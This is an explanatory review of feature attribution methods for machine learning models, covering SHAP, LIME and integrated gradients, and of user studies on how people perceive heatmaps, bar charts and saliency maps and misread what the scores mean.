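# How people read and understand feature attributions: the evidence from user studies

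## What feature attributions are and how understanding is measured

A machine learning model is a mathematical function that a computer fits to past examples and then applies to new cases. The model receives each case as a list of features, which are pieces of information such as a person's age, the words of a review or the pixels of a photograph. Its output for a case is called a prediction. In a standard teaching example that uses records from the 1994 US census, the features include age, education and weekly working hours, and the prediction is the probability that a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

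Some models are small enough for a person to read, but many of the most accurate ones are not. ResNet, a popular design for classifying images, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs roughly 10 billion arithmetic operations on a single picture (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, *Explaining Explanations*, 2018). A feature attribution explains a prediction without following that arithmetic. It gives each feature a numerical score for its influence on the prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes this as distributing credit or blame for the prediction among the inputs.

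Most research on feature attributions is about how to compute the scores. Fewer studies test whether people who see the scores learn how the model behaves, partly because studies with people take time and money, as *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

### The additive form, with an example

The best-known attribution methods share one form. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced the SHAP method, wrote it as a sum:

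$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \phi_1 + \phi_2 + \dots + \phi_M$$

Here $f(x)$ is the model's output for the case $x$, and $M$ is the number of features. The first term, $\phi_0$, is the base value. It is the model's average output, or what one would predict knowing nothing about the case. Each remaining $\phi_i$ is the score of one feature.

Suppose an invented model uses three features to predict whether a person has a high income, and one person's prediction needs explaining. The model's output is in log-odds, the natural logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a high income. Log-odds of 0 mean an even chance, and negative log-odds mean a lower chance. Software often uses log-odds because they can take any value, so adding up scores never gives a probability below 0 or above 1.

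| | Score | Running total in log-odds | Same total as a probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base value | | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Age | +0.6 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| Education | +0.9 | 0.0 | 0.50 |
| Weekly hours | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.45 |

The model gives this person a 45% chance of a high income. Two of the three scores are positive, and all three sum to +1.3, but the base value is so low that the chance stays below 50%. Someone who looks only at the scores could easily think the model predicts a high income.

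The effect of age's +0.6 on the probability also depends on the order in which the scores are added. It raises the probability from 0.18 to 0.29 if it is added first and from 0.31 to 0.45 if it is added last, so it can't be read as 60 percentage points or any other fixed number of points. Some methods avoid log-odds, so two charts that look alike can have different units. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the original form of LIME fits probabilities directly, so its scores are in units of probability. Fitting log-odds would be mathematically more natural, but the scores would then describe a quantity further removed from the model's final decision.

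### Where the scores come from

SHAP takes its scores from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for splitting a payoff among players. Begin at the base value, reveal the features one at a time, and note how far the expected prediction moves at each step. The movements depend on the order of revealing when features interact or go together in the data, so SHAP averages each feature's movement over all possible orders:

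$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features, $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given only the features in $S$, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before feature $i$. With three features, there are six orders to average. Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only solution in which the scores sum exactly to the output, a missing feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes and the feature's contribution stays the same or grows.

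LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) presented in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the case, for example by deleting words at random, and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving the most weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores, and they describe the model's behaviour only for inputs close to that case.

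Integrated gradients suits neural networks, for which a computer can easily find the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input value changes. The gradient at the input being explained can mislead, because if the output has already levelled off there, the gradient is zero even for a feature that alone determined the output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input, such as a black image, to the real input. The scores sum to the output for the real input minus the output for the baseline.

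A generalized additive model, or GAM, needs none of this, because the model is itself a sum of one curve per feature:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$$

The function $g$ sets the scale of the sum, which is log-odds in the income case. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes a software package with a modern version of the GAM. To make a prediction, the software looks up each feature's value on its curve and adds the contributions. In the paper's plot for census data, the curve for age rises between 20 and 50. A person who has seen all the curves has seen the whole model, unless it also includes terms for pairs of features. SHAP and LIME, by contrast, summarize one prediction of a model whose workings people can't otherwise see. Across five datasets, the GAM was about as accurate as well-known models that offer no such curves.

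Two attribution methods can score the same prediction differently without either being wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs change from a baseline of 0 and 0 to their real values of 1 and 3, the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients attributes the whole rise to the input with the value 1, because it is the smaller input all along the straight path from the baseline. Another method changes the inputs one at a time and averages the results over both possible orders. It attributes half the rise to each input, because whichever input changes second produces the whole rise. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

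The methods disagree widely on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the features. Sarpong and Commey attribute much of this disagreement to choices that users rarely see, such as what it means to "not know" a feature. To hide a person's education, software can fill in the education of people drawn from the whole population, or only of people with the same age and hours. The two procedures agree only if the features are independent, and education and working hours probably are not. Sarpong and Commey also warn against reading scores as causes. The +0.9 for education describes how the model's output compares with a reference, so it does not mean that another degree would raise the person's income.

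### How the scores reach the reader

For text and images, the scores usually appear as a saliency map, or heatmap, which colours each word or pixel by its score. Many saliency maps show only importance, with stronger colour for larger influence. Others use one colour for features that raise the output and another for those that lower it. Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate LIME with a model that diagnoses a patient with flu. Sneezing and headache appear in green, as evidence for flu, and the absence of fatigue appears in red, as evidence against it.

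For tables of data, a bar chart is more common. The invented income case looks like this:

```
                lowers | raises
education              |################## +0.9
age                    |############       +0.6
weekly hours       ####|                   -0.2
```

The chart shows the direction and size of each score but omits the base value, so readers can't recover the prediction from it. SHAP's force plot adds the base value, labeled here at −1.5. It lays the scores end to end along a single axis, as segments whose lengths show the sizes of the scores. Segments that raise the output lie to the left of the prediction and point right, and segments that lower it lie to the right and point left. The two groups meet at the prediction, here −0.2.

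All of these are local explanations, meaning that each explains one prediction. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many predictions. The simplest is a bar chart of each feature's average score, ignoring plus and minus signs, but averaging hides how a feature's effect varies between predictions. In SHAP's tutorial *Census income classification with XGBoost*, for example, capital gains change a few people's predictions by a large amount, while age changes everyone's by a smaller amount.

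A dependence plot shows more detail. Each dot is one person, placed horizontally by the value of a feature (say, age 40) and vertically by the score that age received. People of the same age often receive different scores, because in a complex model the effect of age depends on the other features, so the dots spread out vertically. When the model is retrained so that features can't interact, as in the tutorial, the dots fall on a line, much like a GAM's curve. Data scientists tend to see these displays together. Both packages studied in *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) offer a global ranking, a plot for each feature and a chart for a single prediction.

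### Interpretability, completeness and persuasion

A display that people find easy may leave out much of what the model does. Gilpin and colleagues built their survey of explanation methods around this tension. An explanation is *interpretable*, in their terms, if it describes the system in a way people can understand, which depends on the knowledge and biases of whoever is reading. It is *complete* if it describes the system's operation accurately, and more complete the more situations it allows one to anticipate. Printing all 50 million parameters of a network would be a perfectly complete explanation that no one could use. (Writers on integrated gradients use "completeness" for something narrower, the property that the scores sum to the change in output.)

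The two aims pull against each other, and LIME has the conflict written into its formula. It picks the simple model $g$ that minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the real model $f$ near the case, with $\pi_x$ setting what counts as near, and $\Omega$ measures how complicated $g$ is. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues cap the number of words or image patches that may receive a score. Their reason is that no reader can make sense of hundreds of weights. The cap makes the explanation readable by dropping features that may have mattered.

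*Explaining Explanations* sorts explanation methods by what they explain. Some explain a network's *processing*, meaning why an input led to an output. Others explain its *representation*, meaning the information it holds, for instance by finding which unit responds to a texture or an object. The third group is *explanation-producing* systems, which are designed to be easier to explain, such as a network that generates a "because" sentence with its answer. SHAP, LIME and saliency maps explain processing, so even a reader who understands them perfectly learns how inputs relate to an output but little about the information the network holds.

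Gilpin and colleagues also repeat a warning from an earlier paper by Herman. People who judge explanations tend to prefer simple ones, so researchers who rely on their judgments may end up building persuasive systems instead of transparent ones. Gilpin and colleagues go further and call it unethical to raise trust with a simplified description whose limits the user cannot understand, and worse to tune the description so that it hides a system's faults. They would let users trade simplicity for detail, and would judge a method by how it behaves across that range. Their survey is conceptual and had no participants, so it gives a reason to worry about persuasion but does not measure how often pleasing explanations mislead people.

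### Faithful, plausible, understood

A "good" explanation can mean one that is faithful, plausible, or understood by its reader. Faithfulness, which some papers call correctness or fidelity, is how accurately the explanation reflects what drives the model. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, which depends on what that person expects. Neither guarantees that the reader understands the explanation.

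An explanation can look wrong to a reader and still describe the model accurately. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation was absurd as an account of the post's argument, but it was apparently right about the classifier, and it exposed a model that would fail elsewhere. A display that highlighted only religious words would have looked better but concealed the fault.

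Researchers can test plausibility by comparing scores with human judgments. In language research, they usually ask people to mark the words that justify the true label, then measure how much the model's explanation overlaps with those marks. In a tutorial for language researchers, *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*, Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues (2022) question using these marks as a gold standard, because the words people consider necessary or sufficient are not always the ones a trained model needs. A similar doubt applies to tests of whether an attribution falls inside a box a person drew around the object in a photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a picture of a butterfly in which the leaf beneath it also received high scores and may well have helped the network. Lundberg and Lee count better agreement with human intuition among SHAP's merits, but that agreement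 is evidence of faithfulness only where people already know how the model works.

Faithfulness has to be tested by experiment rather than by asking for opinions. One method is to delete or alter the features with the highest scores and check whether the prediction changes as much as it should. But a photograph with parts removed is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the prediction drastically. Another method is to use artificial data in which the experimenter has planted the decisive feature, so its location is known. But a model can be accurate on such data without using the planted feature. Baer and colleagues, who review both methods, add that the two can give conflicting results for the same explanation.

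### Measuring whether a reader has understood

Researchers want to observe the reader's mental model, which is a person's working idea of how a system or tool behaves, but they can only infer it from what people do and say. A person in such a study also holds more than one mental model. Baer and colleagues borrow a distinction from Kenny and colleagues between a person's model of the subject matter (what makes incomes high), of the AI system (what this classifier does with age), and of the explanation (what the colours mean). A person can do well on a test by relying on any of the three.

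The most direct test of understanding is a question about the display that has a right answer, such as which feature ranks third in importance. Such questions identify people who cannot read the display, and scoring the answers requires no judgment. But a right answer doesn't show that someone understands the scores or the prediction. In the income example, someone could correctly name education as the feature with the largest score while wrongly believing that the model predicts a high income, or that +0.9 means 90%.

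Forward simulation tests more of a person's understanding by asking them to predict a model's output from an input, usually shown with its explanation. Baer and colleagues asked 200 people to predict the output of an imaginary AI that sorted curves into two classes. A heatmap marked the stretch of the curve that supposedly decided the class, more accurately for some participants than for others. Everyone had 20 practice trials with feedback on the AI's answer, then 20 test trials without feedback. Guessing would have given 50% correct.

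People can score well in forward simulation without understanding the model. Those who know the subject may predict the sensible answer and be right whenever the model is sensible too. If they are shown signed scores and a base value, they can also add −1.5 + 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.2, get a number below zero, and answer "no" without knowing how the model treats education in general. The curve study guarded against both. Its curves were artificial, so no outside knowledge applied. The heatmap showed where the decisive stretch was but not whether it held a peak or a valley, so participants had to look at the curve and work out the rule. Boyd-Graber and colleagues also cite evidence from human-computer interaction research that success on simplified tasks like forward simulation poorly predicts whether an explanation helps people in their actual work, and they urge researchers to test the real task with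 its real users.

Researchers can also ask participants to describe the model's rule in words. In the curve study, 51 people saw fully correct heatmaps, and 23 of them predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly. Only 12 of those 23 named the peaks and valleys that decided the class. Nine described some other pattern, and two reported no pattern. Some may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the model's rule, while others may have known the rule but struggled to put such abstract shapes into words. Someone also has to judge the descriptions. Two coders sorted all 200 into correct, incorrect and none, and at first agreed on 173. A participant who wrote little more than "peaks" could count as correct without having understood much.

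The simplest measure is a self-rating: participants rate their confidence from 1 to 7, or how far they agree that they understood how the AI works. This measures perceived understanding, while the other measures test demonstrated understanding. Baer and colleagues used five statements adapted from a common satisfaction questionnaire. Answers to the five correlated strongly with one another (0.65 to 0.83) but weakly with success in forward simulation (0.24 or less when averaged over the groups). The answers seem to have reflected a general liking for the explanations more than an ability to predict the AI. Ratings are therefore weak evidence that someone understands a model, and they would be misleading for an explanation that people merely find pleasing. They can still be informative about effort or satisfaction, which test scores don't measure.

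## Reading the size of a score from colours and bars

Attributions usually show a score as a shade of colour or the length of a bar, and the reader has to judge from this how much the feature mattered. People often rate the importance of two words differently even when both are the same shade of red, although this step takes no knowledge of the model and should be the easiest part of understanding an attribution.

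Colour became a common way to mark words partly because the alternatives are awkward. *Visualizing textual models with in-text and word-as-pixel highlighting* (2016) lists bold type, underlining and larger letters among the options. It reports that colour worked well in preliminary experiments, while text of varying size was often hard to read. It also mentions that colours can be a problem for colour-blind readers, and that a designer can put bars beside the words instead.

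### Rating words with random colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether laypeople read a heatmap's colours as intended. They showed 50 crowdworkers the same 150 short sentences from online reviews, each with colours that supposedly explained how an AI had classified its sentiment. Word backgrounds ranged from white, for no influence, to pure red, for the most. Participants rated how important one word per sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers analysed 7,442 of the 7,500 ratings, after removing very slow answers and very long words.

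The researchers drew the scores behind the colours at random for each participant, rather than taking them from an AI model. They wanted to cover the whole range of shades evenly and to study how people read any scores, including ones that make no sense, since even a faithful explanation of a strange model may contain such scores. Random scores also separate the effect of a word's colour from the effect of its meaning. A real sentiment model would probably give "horrible" a high score nearly every time, so it would be unclear whether people rated the word highly because of its colour or its meaning.

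The font gave every letter the same width, so a word's coloured area was proportional to its length. The researchers included three trap sentences in the last two thirds of the session to detect people who had stopped paying attention, and they replaced the one worker who failed all three. They left out a practice round because they wanted to see whether ratings changed with experience.

Each rating could depend on the colour, the word, the sentence, the person and the moment, all at once. To separate these influences, Schuff and colleagues used an ordinal generalized additive mixed model, or GAMM. It is a GAM with some additions, and here it predicts people's ratings:

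$$\text{impression} = f_1(\text{colour}) + f_2(\text{word length}) + f_3(\text{sentence length}) + \dots + \text{adjustments}$$

The software estimates each curve from the ratings, and flattens a curve almost completely if the data don't support it. The adjustments, which make the model "mixed", allow for a person who rates everything high or a sentence that tends to get high ratings. "Ordinal" means that the model treats the seven ratings as ordered categories. It assumes that a person's impression lies on a continuous hidden scale, and estimates the six cut points that separate one rating from the next. In this study the cut points were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22, so an impression of 4.0 corresponds to a rating of 4 and an impression of 6.0 to a rating of 5. One step on the rating scale is about two units on the hidden scale.

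### What moved the ratings

Colour had by far the largest effect. Its F value, which compares the variation a term accounts for with the leftover noise, was about 729. The next largest F values for single factors were 4.4 for a colour's rank within its sentence and 4.2 for word length. Because F values depend on the amount of data, the hidden scale shows the size of an effect better. Going from white to full red moved the impression by more than ten units on that scale, enough to move a rating from one end of the rating scale to the other. Word length moved it by less than one unit, or under half a rating step.

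The word-length curve rises up to about eight letters and then falls. The rise may be because longer words have larger coloured patches. Schuff and colleagues explain the fall only in part. The effect of length also depended on how common the word was (F = 6.6 for the interaction). At the extremes of length and frequency, the fitted impressions differ by about 2.5 units, which is more than a full rating step, though very common long words hardly exist.

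Because of the effect of rank, the same red looked less important when other words in the sentence were redder. Participants' comments support this. One counted four shades in "Absolutely amazing job !", judged "Absolutely" to be the third darkest, and so rated it 3 out of 7. Ratings were also lower in longer sentences. Schuff and colleagues suggest that longer sentences show a wider range of colours, which makes people less willing to give the highest ratings.

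Ratings rose during the session and were still rising at the 150th sentence. The researchers guess that people start cautiously, to leave room for darker colours, and adjust once they have seen the range. Someone who inspects a model through only a handful of explanations may never get past this cautious phase.

Sentiment also affected the ratings, which were lowest for mildly positive words and rose towards both strongly negative and strongly positive ones. Since the colours were random, the extra importance must have come from the readers, who seem to have let what would matter to them influence their answers about the model. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they were unsure why it would be important "even though the AI coded it as red".

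Some people saw no colour in words that were faintly coloured. One participant wrote of such a word, "It probably didn't even notice the last name." Participants also differed in how high their ratings were overall and in how steeply their ratings rose with colour. The curves describe an average reader, and an individual reader's ratings may differ noticeably from them.

### Repeats in German and with real scores

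Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment with 25 German speakers, who gave 3,750 ratings, to test whether the result held beyond one set of reviews. The AI's supposed task was now to check facts, and the scores were again random. Colour, word length, sentence length and order of display all had significant effects again. The order effect levelled off after about half the sentences, possibly because the German sentences were longer and people saw more colours on each screen. Word length stopped mattering only after about 15 letters, which the researchers attributed to the length of German words and the language's use of compounds.

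The German study also showed effects that the English one had not. Ratings were higher by an estimated 1.9 units for words in full capitals and 0.4 for words with a capital first letter. The estimate for full capitals is very uncertain, with a standard error of almost 1. Ratings also varied with a word's grammatical role. Expressions of time such as "today" and numbers such as "one" received higher ratings, perhaps because they help a person decide whether a sentence is true.

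In the other repeat, the researchers replaced random scores with integrated gradients from a real sentiment model. Sixty new participants gave 9,000 ratings of English reviews, but only 3,000 were for the plain heatmap, because each person saw three displays with 50 sentences each. Colour again had by far the largest effect, with an F value of 283 against 4.2 for word length. Colour rank also had an effect again, and word frequency had one for the first time. Sentence length, sentiment and order had no significant effects, which may be due as much to having fewer ratings as to using real scores.

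### The influence of neighbouring words

A word-level heatmap scores "New" and "York" separately, but people read them together. The same five researchers therefore ran two further experiments, reported in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023). They kept the interface and the question almost the same. The texts were 150 English sentences from Wikipedia, and the AI's supposed task was to tell facts from non-facts. The analysis covers 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP scores from a real language model. The researchers counted two adjacent words as a phrase if the words formed a grammatical unit and occurred together unusually often in Wikipedia.

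When the scores were random, the shade of a neighbouring word could change how important a word seemed. If the word on the left belonged to the same phrase and the rated word had a medium shade, the rating moved towards the neighbour's shade, so a dark "New" made "York" seem more important. Jacovi and colleagues call this assimilation. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, called contrast, where a dark neighbour made the rated word seem less important. A right-hand neighbour within the phrase had no significant effect.

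With SHAP scores, only the right-hand neighbour within the phrase had a significant effect. It produced assimilation for pale words and contrast for medium ones. The researchers suspect that the results differed from those with random scores because the SHAP scores of adjacent words depend on each other. They also suggest an explanation from psychology, that taking in a whole leads to assimilation and looking at details leads to contrast, but they did not test it. Both experiments support the claim that neighbours have an effect, but not a rule about which neighbour has it or in which direction.

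The neighbour effects were small, with F values of 1.5 or less, compared with 581 for colour in the experiment with random scores. In the SHAP experiment, the F value for colour was only 19, compared with 4.4 for word length and 1.1 for the neighbour. That experiment had fewer participants, and the SHAP scores were not spread evenly over the range of shades. Colour's large lead is therefore partly because some experiments used every shade equally often. In a heatmap where most words are similarly pale, colour tells the reader less, and other influences can have more effect.

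The table shows which effects reached statistical significance in the five experiments. The three experiments on the left are from Schuff and colleagues, and the two on the right are from Jacovi and colleagues.

| Influence on the rating | English reviews, random scores (50 people) | German, random scores (25) | English reviews, integrated gradients (60) | Wikipedia, random scores (64) | Wikipedia, SHAP scores (36) |
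|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of display | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Colour rank in sentence | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Word frequency | no | no | yes | no | no |
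| Position in sentence | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Sentiment | yes | not tested | no | not tested | not tested |

Word length is the only influence besides colour that appeared every time, though order of display was almost as consistent. The evidence for the other influences is weaker. Each analysis tested many factors, and most also tested pairs of factors, so a few significant results could be due to chance. The text of the Wikipedia paper lists capital letters among the effects in both of its experiments, but its statistics for SHAP scores show no significant effect (p = 0.71). The same team ran all five experiments, using one style of interface and one population, people who do online tasks for pay. Jacovi and colleagues present their results as proof that such effects exist in a common setting, not as an estimate for every setting.

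### The lack of a correct rating

The experiments show that two words with the same colour can receive different ratings on average. They can't show that people overrate long words and underrate short ones, because the ratings have no ground truth, as Schuff and colleagues acknowledge. The display doesn't specify whether a half-saturated red should be rated 3, 4 or 5. The inconsistency is still enough to call the effect of word length or display order a distortion, because neither has anything to do with the score.

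Colour rank is a more doubtful case, because it is sensible to judge each shade against the others in the sentence, especially before seeing how dark the colours can get. The order effect may partly be the same behaviour, as people learn the scale.

The wording of the question also matters, because participants rated how important they thought a word was *to the model*, not how red it was. Someone who doubts the explanation may give a bright red full stop a lower rating, and random colours gave people more reason to doubt than most real explanations would. Sentiment may therefore have influenced the ratings because people misread the colours, or because they read them correctly but didn't believe them. Asking a question with a right answer, such as which of two words has the higher score, would distinguish between these explanations. It would also show how often people get the order wrong,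 which average ratings don't.

### Bars and corrected colours

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies, and the study with integrated gradients compared both with the plain heatmap.

The simpler remedy was to draw a bar for each word, in an area separate from the text. All bars have the same width, so a long word's bar is no bigger than that of a short word with the same score. The top and bottom of the drawing area mark the highest and lowest possible scores, which gives the reader fixed points for comparison.

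The other remedy keeps the heatmap but changes its colours in advance to cancel the expected misreading, using the GAMM from the original English study.

1. For each word, the GAMM predicts how important the word will seem, given its colour, length, sentence and so on. The prediction is an average over all 7,500 combinations of participant and sentence in the original data.
2. The GAMM also predicts how important the same score would seem on a reference word. To choose this word, the researchers drew 10,001 random combinations of word properties and took the one with the median prediction.
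3. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated bias. If it is positive, the software makes the word slightly paler, and if it is negative, slightly redder.
4. The software goes through the sentence word by word and repeats the whole round many times with shrinking steps. It can't fix each word once and move on, because changing one colour changes the ranks of the others.

In the example "many thanks 2scompany ...", the GAMM predicted that "thanks" would look too important and the rest not important enough. After 100 rounds "thanks" was paler, the other parts were redder, and nearly all the predicted bias had gone. But this was only the GAMM's prediction, and the researchers still had to test the colours on people.

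The results for the 60 participants were mixed. The table lists p-values, where a low value means the pattern would be unlikely if the factor had no effect.

| Influence on the rating | Plain heatmap | Bars | Corrected heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | <0.0001 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Order of display | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.64 |
| Sentence length | 0.23 | 0.90 | <0.0001 |
| Sentiment | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
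| Rank of the score in its sentence | 0.0002 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Word frequency | <0.0001 | <0.0001 | <0.0001 |
| Position in sentence | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Capital letters | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

Bars removed the word-length effect, leaving an almost perfectly flat fitted curve. This is the study's clearest success, and it supports the idea that the size of the coloured patch had been misleading people. The effect of rank remained, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the bars' fixed top and bottom to remove it. Bars also lowered ratings by 0.6 units overall, which is neither better nor worse because there is no correct rating.

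Colour correction flattened the curve for display order, which the researchers count as a success, but the order effect wasn't significant for the plain heatmap in this study either, so there was little to remove. The correction replaced the old word-length effect with a different one, and effects of sentence length, sentiment and capital letters appeared with it that the plain heatmap had not shown. The correction also raised ratings by 1.1 units overall.

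The reference word may be one weakness of the correction. It was 24.6 letters long, but the researchers had dropped all words of 20 letters or more before fitting the GAMM, so the predictions for it were extrapolations. A correction for an average reader also can't suit people who use the scale as differently as these participants did. Even if the correction worked, the colours would no longer stand for the scores in a fixed way, and a careful reader who compared two shades would be misled. For text, bars are better supported than colours, though only by one comparison on short reviews.

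### Heatmaps over photographs

Viewers of image attributions have to weigh bright areas against dim ones. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, compared three displays of the same scores: a heatmap, contour lines, and a mask that shows only the pixels above a threshold. Ninety people, 30 for each display, worked through 60 photographs. For each photograph, they saw nine versions of their display, which differed in how much of the range of scores was visible, and picked every version that captured the object.

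People were more forgiving of maps that covered too much than of maps that covered too little. On average, they accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when the map spilled beyond the object and 2.4 when it missed much of the object. When the map spilled over, they accepted about four versions with a heatmap or contours but only 2.6 with a mask, which gives every visible pixel the same weight. Graded colours let viewers dismiss the dim areas, so these viewers did use the sizes of the scores. Heatmaps and contours did about equally well, but people found contours more tiring.

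Pilot tests for the same study gave results similar to the findings on words. When participants saw one map at a time, their answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the maps, so Zhao and colleagues switched to showing nine together. A shade of colour seems hard to judge without others to compare it with.

The task was to judge whether a map fits an object, which is closer to judging plausibility than to reading a score. A lenient viewer could miss that a model relies on the background.

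Colour schemes can also affect how confident people feel when reading heatmaps. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) gave 455 people heatmaps in one of three schemes. Two were common blue-to-red schemes, and the third, Cividis, was designed for people with colour-vision deficiencies. Visually impaired participants performed about as well as the others but were less confident. Cividis did not close this confidence gap and sometimes widened it.

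The comparison is weak evidence of how well people read the maps, because hardly anyone could do the task. Average accuracy was 51%, while average confidence was 73%. Participants gave a positive answer in 70% of the cases where it was right and 67% of the cases where it was wrong, so they barely distinguished the two. With performance this poor, a better colour scheme would have been unlikely to make a measurable difference.

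### Whether a misread score would change a decision

None of the experiments on words asked participants to make a decision using the explanation, so the effect of word length on decisions has to be estimated. In the original English study, the full range of colour shifted perceived importance by more than ten units on the hidden scale, while word length shifted it by less than one. On average, the word-length effect is therefore equivalent to changing the score by less than a tenth of its range. A difference in length could easily make a word with a score of 0.45 look more important than one with a score of 0.50, but no difference in length will make a word with a score of 0.3 look more important than one with a score of 0.9.

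Distortions of this size are mostly harmless to someone who only wants to know which one or two words mattered most. They matter more in a long list of middling scores, where readers may put the words in the wrong order. They could also matter when someone is looking for faults in a model. The tokens that reveal a fault are often short and meaningless, like the "Re" from message headers in LIME's newsgroup example. Readers tend to underrate such tokens, as the participant who gave the red full stop a 3 did, so they may be slow to notice that a model relies on them.

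Reviews of behaviour suggest that other factors usually matter more than the display. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025), a systematic review of studies with saliency maps for images, found that the AI's accuracy strongly affected outcomes, while factors related to the explanation had "surprisingly little impact". It also found that the task mattered a great deal, and that maps helped most convincingly when success depended on knowing where to look. In such tasks, viewers need to find the bright area but not judge how bright it is, so small errors in reading brightness would do no harm.

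Readers may also not look closely enough for a subtle distortion to matter. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often did not read the explanations in detail, although the researchers had designed their studies assuming that everyone would look at all of them equally carefully. The rating experiments made participants pay attention by asking about one word at a time, but people who skim may misread scores in cruder ways.

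Eye tracking could show which parts of a display people look at, but recent studies have used it for other questions. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* found no correlation between how often physicians' eyes rested on an explanation and how they rated it. Han, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, tracked 56 clinically trained people as they read chest X-rays with an AI's advice. When the advice was wrong, those who could open a card describing where to look and what to look for moved their eyes between the advice and the X-ray more often than those without the card. The card was text and deliberately had no heatmap, so the study measured how people check advice, not how they read scores.

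## Knowing what a score stands for

Someone can read the scores on a chart correctly and still misunderstand what they mean. In the income example, education has a score of +0.9 and the longest bar on the chart. If SHAP produced the score, it means that revealing this person's education raises the model's expected log-odds by 0.9, averaged over all the orders in which the three features could be revealed. Few people would guess that from a bar chart. At least four simpler but incorrect interpretations come more naturally.

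### A change in probability

The number of percentage points that +0.9 adds varies, as it does for age's +0.6, though a reader may think it is fixed. Adding the score to the base value alone raises the chance of a high income by about 17 points (from 18% to 35%). Adding it after all the other scores raises the chance by about 20 points (from 25% to 45%), and adding it for someone already at 98% raises it by only about 1 point.

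The effect on the odds does not depend on the other features. Adding 0.9 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5. Adding it to the base value, for example, turns odds of about 1 to 4.5 into odds of about 1 to 1.8. This reading is correct, but it helps only people who are used to thinking in odds.

### The effect of changing the feature

A reader may also take +0.9 to mean that more education would raise the prediction. Suppose the income model adds up one curve per feature, and the population divides equally into people with 10, 12, 14 and 16 years of education. SHAP's score for education is then the height of the education curve at the person's value, minus the curve's average height. The person has 14 years. Three invented models, whose curves are measured here from their averages, all give a score of +0.9:

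| Years of education | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.9 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 12 | −0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| 14 (this person) | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| 16 | +1.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| **Chance of a high income now** | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| **Chance with 16 years** | 60% | 45% | 29% |

If all three models treat age and hours the same way, their bar charts for this person are identical. But two more years of education would raise the prediction in Model A, leave it unchanged in Model B and lower it in Model C. The score compares this person with the average, so it doesn't show how the prediction would change with education from 14 years.

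*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) tested whether lay people notice this gap, using SHAP scores for applicants who wanted a higher credit card limit. The researchers first interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. All nine could rank the features and tell which ones had lowered the applicant's result. But four also thought the scores showed how the prediction would change if a feature changed. One said of the features with negative scores that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

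The researchers then ran an online study with 316 people, 54 of whom saw the scores with only a brief note on what they meant. Each person answered ten questions about two new applicants. The display contained the answers to four questions, and the right answer to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The 54 people were right on 67.6% of the answerable questions and 28.7% of the unanswerable ones.

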